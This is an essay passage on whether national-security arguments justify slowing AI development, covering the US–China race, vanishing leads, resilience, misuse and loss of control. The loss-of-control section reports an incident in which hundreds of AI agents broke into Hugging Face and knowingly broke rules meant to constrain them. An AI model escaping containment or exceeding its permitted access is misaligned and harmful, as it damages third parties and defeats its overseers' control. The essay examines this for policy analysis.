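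The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is harder to interpret. The plan calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the AI race, as *Against racing to AGI* notes. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, describes a government that treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing.

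The administration's actions do not fit the language of a single finish line well. It wanted to export American chips, software and standards as widely as possible. Rendall and colleagues point out that it also repeatedly loosened controls on sales to China, allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips there under certain conditions. A government that expected China to use those chips to gain power over the United States would not sell them. The administration seems to have wanted to win a general technology race. By Futerman's account, the government is therefore short of the valley, and public worries and fear of the AI itself could still slow AI development.

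Amodei tested the second of these possibilities in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* asked governments to slow AI mainly because people might lose control of it, a danger that comes from the AI rather than from China. Trump replied by pointing to China and expressing confidence in himself. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times headline in which he says that a smart president is all the country needs to rein in AI. His appeal to China fits the pattern Sears describes, in which a rival displaces the shared danger. But Amodei had also asked Washington to keep chips from China, so he gave both Trump and Beijing a national argument along with the universal one.

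Less than two weeks later, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

The announcement counts against the most pessimistic reading of Sears, in which rivalry rules out even a conversation. It also weakens the claim that national security officials would never discuss superintelligence with an adversary. But talking commits neither side to much, and the Soviet Union and the United States were talking throughout 1946. The difference in names may only reflect translation, or it may mean that China still thinks of AI more broadly than the Americans do.

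The dialogue's results will be better evidence than its existence. Agreed limits on training, with some way to check them, would support Futerman's hope that rivals can reason their way to restraint. If the two governments only warn each other about accidents, the result will be more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which made crises less dangerous but removed no missiles. If either government used the talks to find out how far ahead it was and then announced a larger national project, the valley of doom would seem to describe what had happened well.

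### Leads that vanish

Several security arguments for restraint don't need the premise of decisive strategic advantage, and one starts by denying it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against giving up safety rules to win the AI race. He says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If leads disappear that quickly, a country that sacrifices safety to gain one will soon lose it and still face the danger.

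The figure comes from test scores, which can converge even when one country is well ahead in ways the tests don't measure. It also predates the latest acceleration in AI. Still, it fits with Epoch AI's finding that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Abiri's argument would fail if a short lead could become decisive during an intelligence explosion, and he can't rely on that argument while also writing of a "potentially irreversible advantage" for whoever deploys AGI first.

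His argument supports regulation more clearly than it supports slowing. He wants early limits that countries can verify, including shared protection for model weights and joint safety testing. But he also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty for companies and investors. If he is right, the rules he wants might make AI development faster as well as safer, so a government that needed five more years to prepare would have to seek a different policy.

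### Surviving the accidents

RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy, which focuses on surviving the transition to AGI, avoids the premise in a different way. Frelinger and Mueller treat belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage as a cause of dangerous racing. But they don't want to slow AI down, so their proposal supports only stronger defences.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a country that wants to win a reason to build such defences. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, because companies are putting unpredictable systems into networks already too complicated for anyone to foresee how failures will combine. A country's net gain from AI is then the benefit minus the harm from these accidents, added up over many years.

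A country's ability to cope with the harms of advanced AI can matter more than being first to adopt it. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from AI but loses 40 a year to accidents and misuse. Another country starts a year later and gains the same amount, but loses only 20 a year. Four years after the first country started, each has a net gain of 240, and from then on the latecomer is ahead.

Jackson doesn't ask anyone to slow down, and most of his advice is about how people deploy AI rather than how companies develop it. But he weakens the main objection to slowing. If a year's delay harms a country so little that better management can make up for it, security officials can accept the delay. This holds only if the first country can't use its extra year to end the competition. The resilience argument therefore works only if the premise is false, while the Manhattan Trap depends on someone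 believing it.

### Weapons in more hands

Security officials already worry about weapons in the hands of terrorists and small hostile states, and AI might supply those weapons. Abiri fears that models could guide a group with modest equipment through making a pathogen more dangerous and spreading it. Such an attack could kill a great many people without giving anyone control of the world.

The risk of misuse is a stronger reason to slow AI if a decisive strategic advantage is less likely. If leads are short, a dangerous ability that appears in one laboratory will soon be widely available. At the lag of four to seven months that Epoch AI measured, the world would have about half a year between a company building a model that could help someone make a pathogen and somebody releasing a similar model for anyone to download. Vaccine factories and systems for screening DNA orders take much longer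 to build. A government that can't keep the model secret or prepare in time has a reason to delay its creation.

Futerman thinks this might lead a government concerned only with its national interest to suppress further development and seek an agreement with China. He doubts it would, because officials would be tempted to think that better AI of their own was the only defence against AI in the wrong hands. They could use the same advanced models to design vaccines and find weaknesses in software. A government might also restrict only the few dangerous abilities and let everything else continue.

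The case for slowing AI is therefore strongest where attackers benefit sooner than defenders, as they may in biology, and it holds only until the defences are ready. A slowdown would also have to cover more than two countries. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, and they expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would give governments more time, but they would have to use it to build defences.

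### Loss of control as a security threat

An AI system that escapes its developers' control threatens the state even if that state has no foreign rivals, and it might attack a power grid or a bank long before it could defeat an army.

A real case occurred in July 2026, when the swarm of OpenAI agents that later alarmed Amodei broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems pursuing reward will knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them.

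Whether the incident helps the case for slowing AI depends on what people blame. No foreign government or criminal was behind the attack, which makes it easier to blame the AI itself, but people can still blame the engineering. If agents escaped because a test was badly isolated, that is a reason to isolate tests properly, which a company could do while training a more powerful model.

Loss of control supports slowing AI if AI is improving faster than the methods of containing it. Stronger defences are enough if containment keeps up. But if each generation of agents escapes protections that held the last one, new defences will keep arriving too late, and the remaining option is to delay the next generation. Of the security arguments that don't rely on the premise, this one makes the most direct case for slowing development itself, because the danger begins in the laboratory, before anyone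 has deployed or stolen the AI.

A case based on the risk of losing control of AI may still fail to persuade. RAND's model of the race suggests that countries will still have reasons to accelerate even when the model includes the harm from losing control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the problem to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. An official who thinks this way has already accepted something like the premise, so a campaigner would need to explain why winning would not make the country safe.

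Unlike fear of a rival's victory, fear of losing control does give countries a reason to help each other. If China expects an American superintelligence to obey Washington, every American improvement in controlling AI makes China's position worse. But if both countries fear that the system will obey nobody, they both benefit when either gets better at controlling it. Rendall and colleagues therefore want governments to share methods of controlling AI even if they can't agree on a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.
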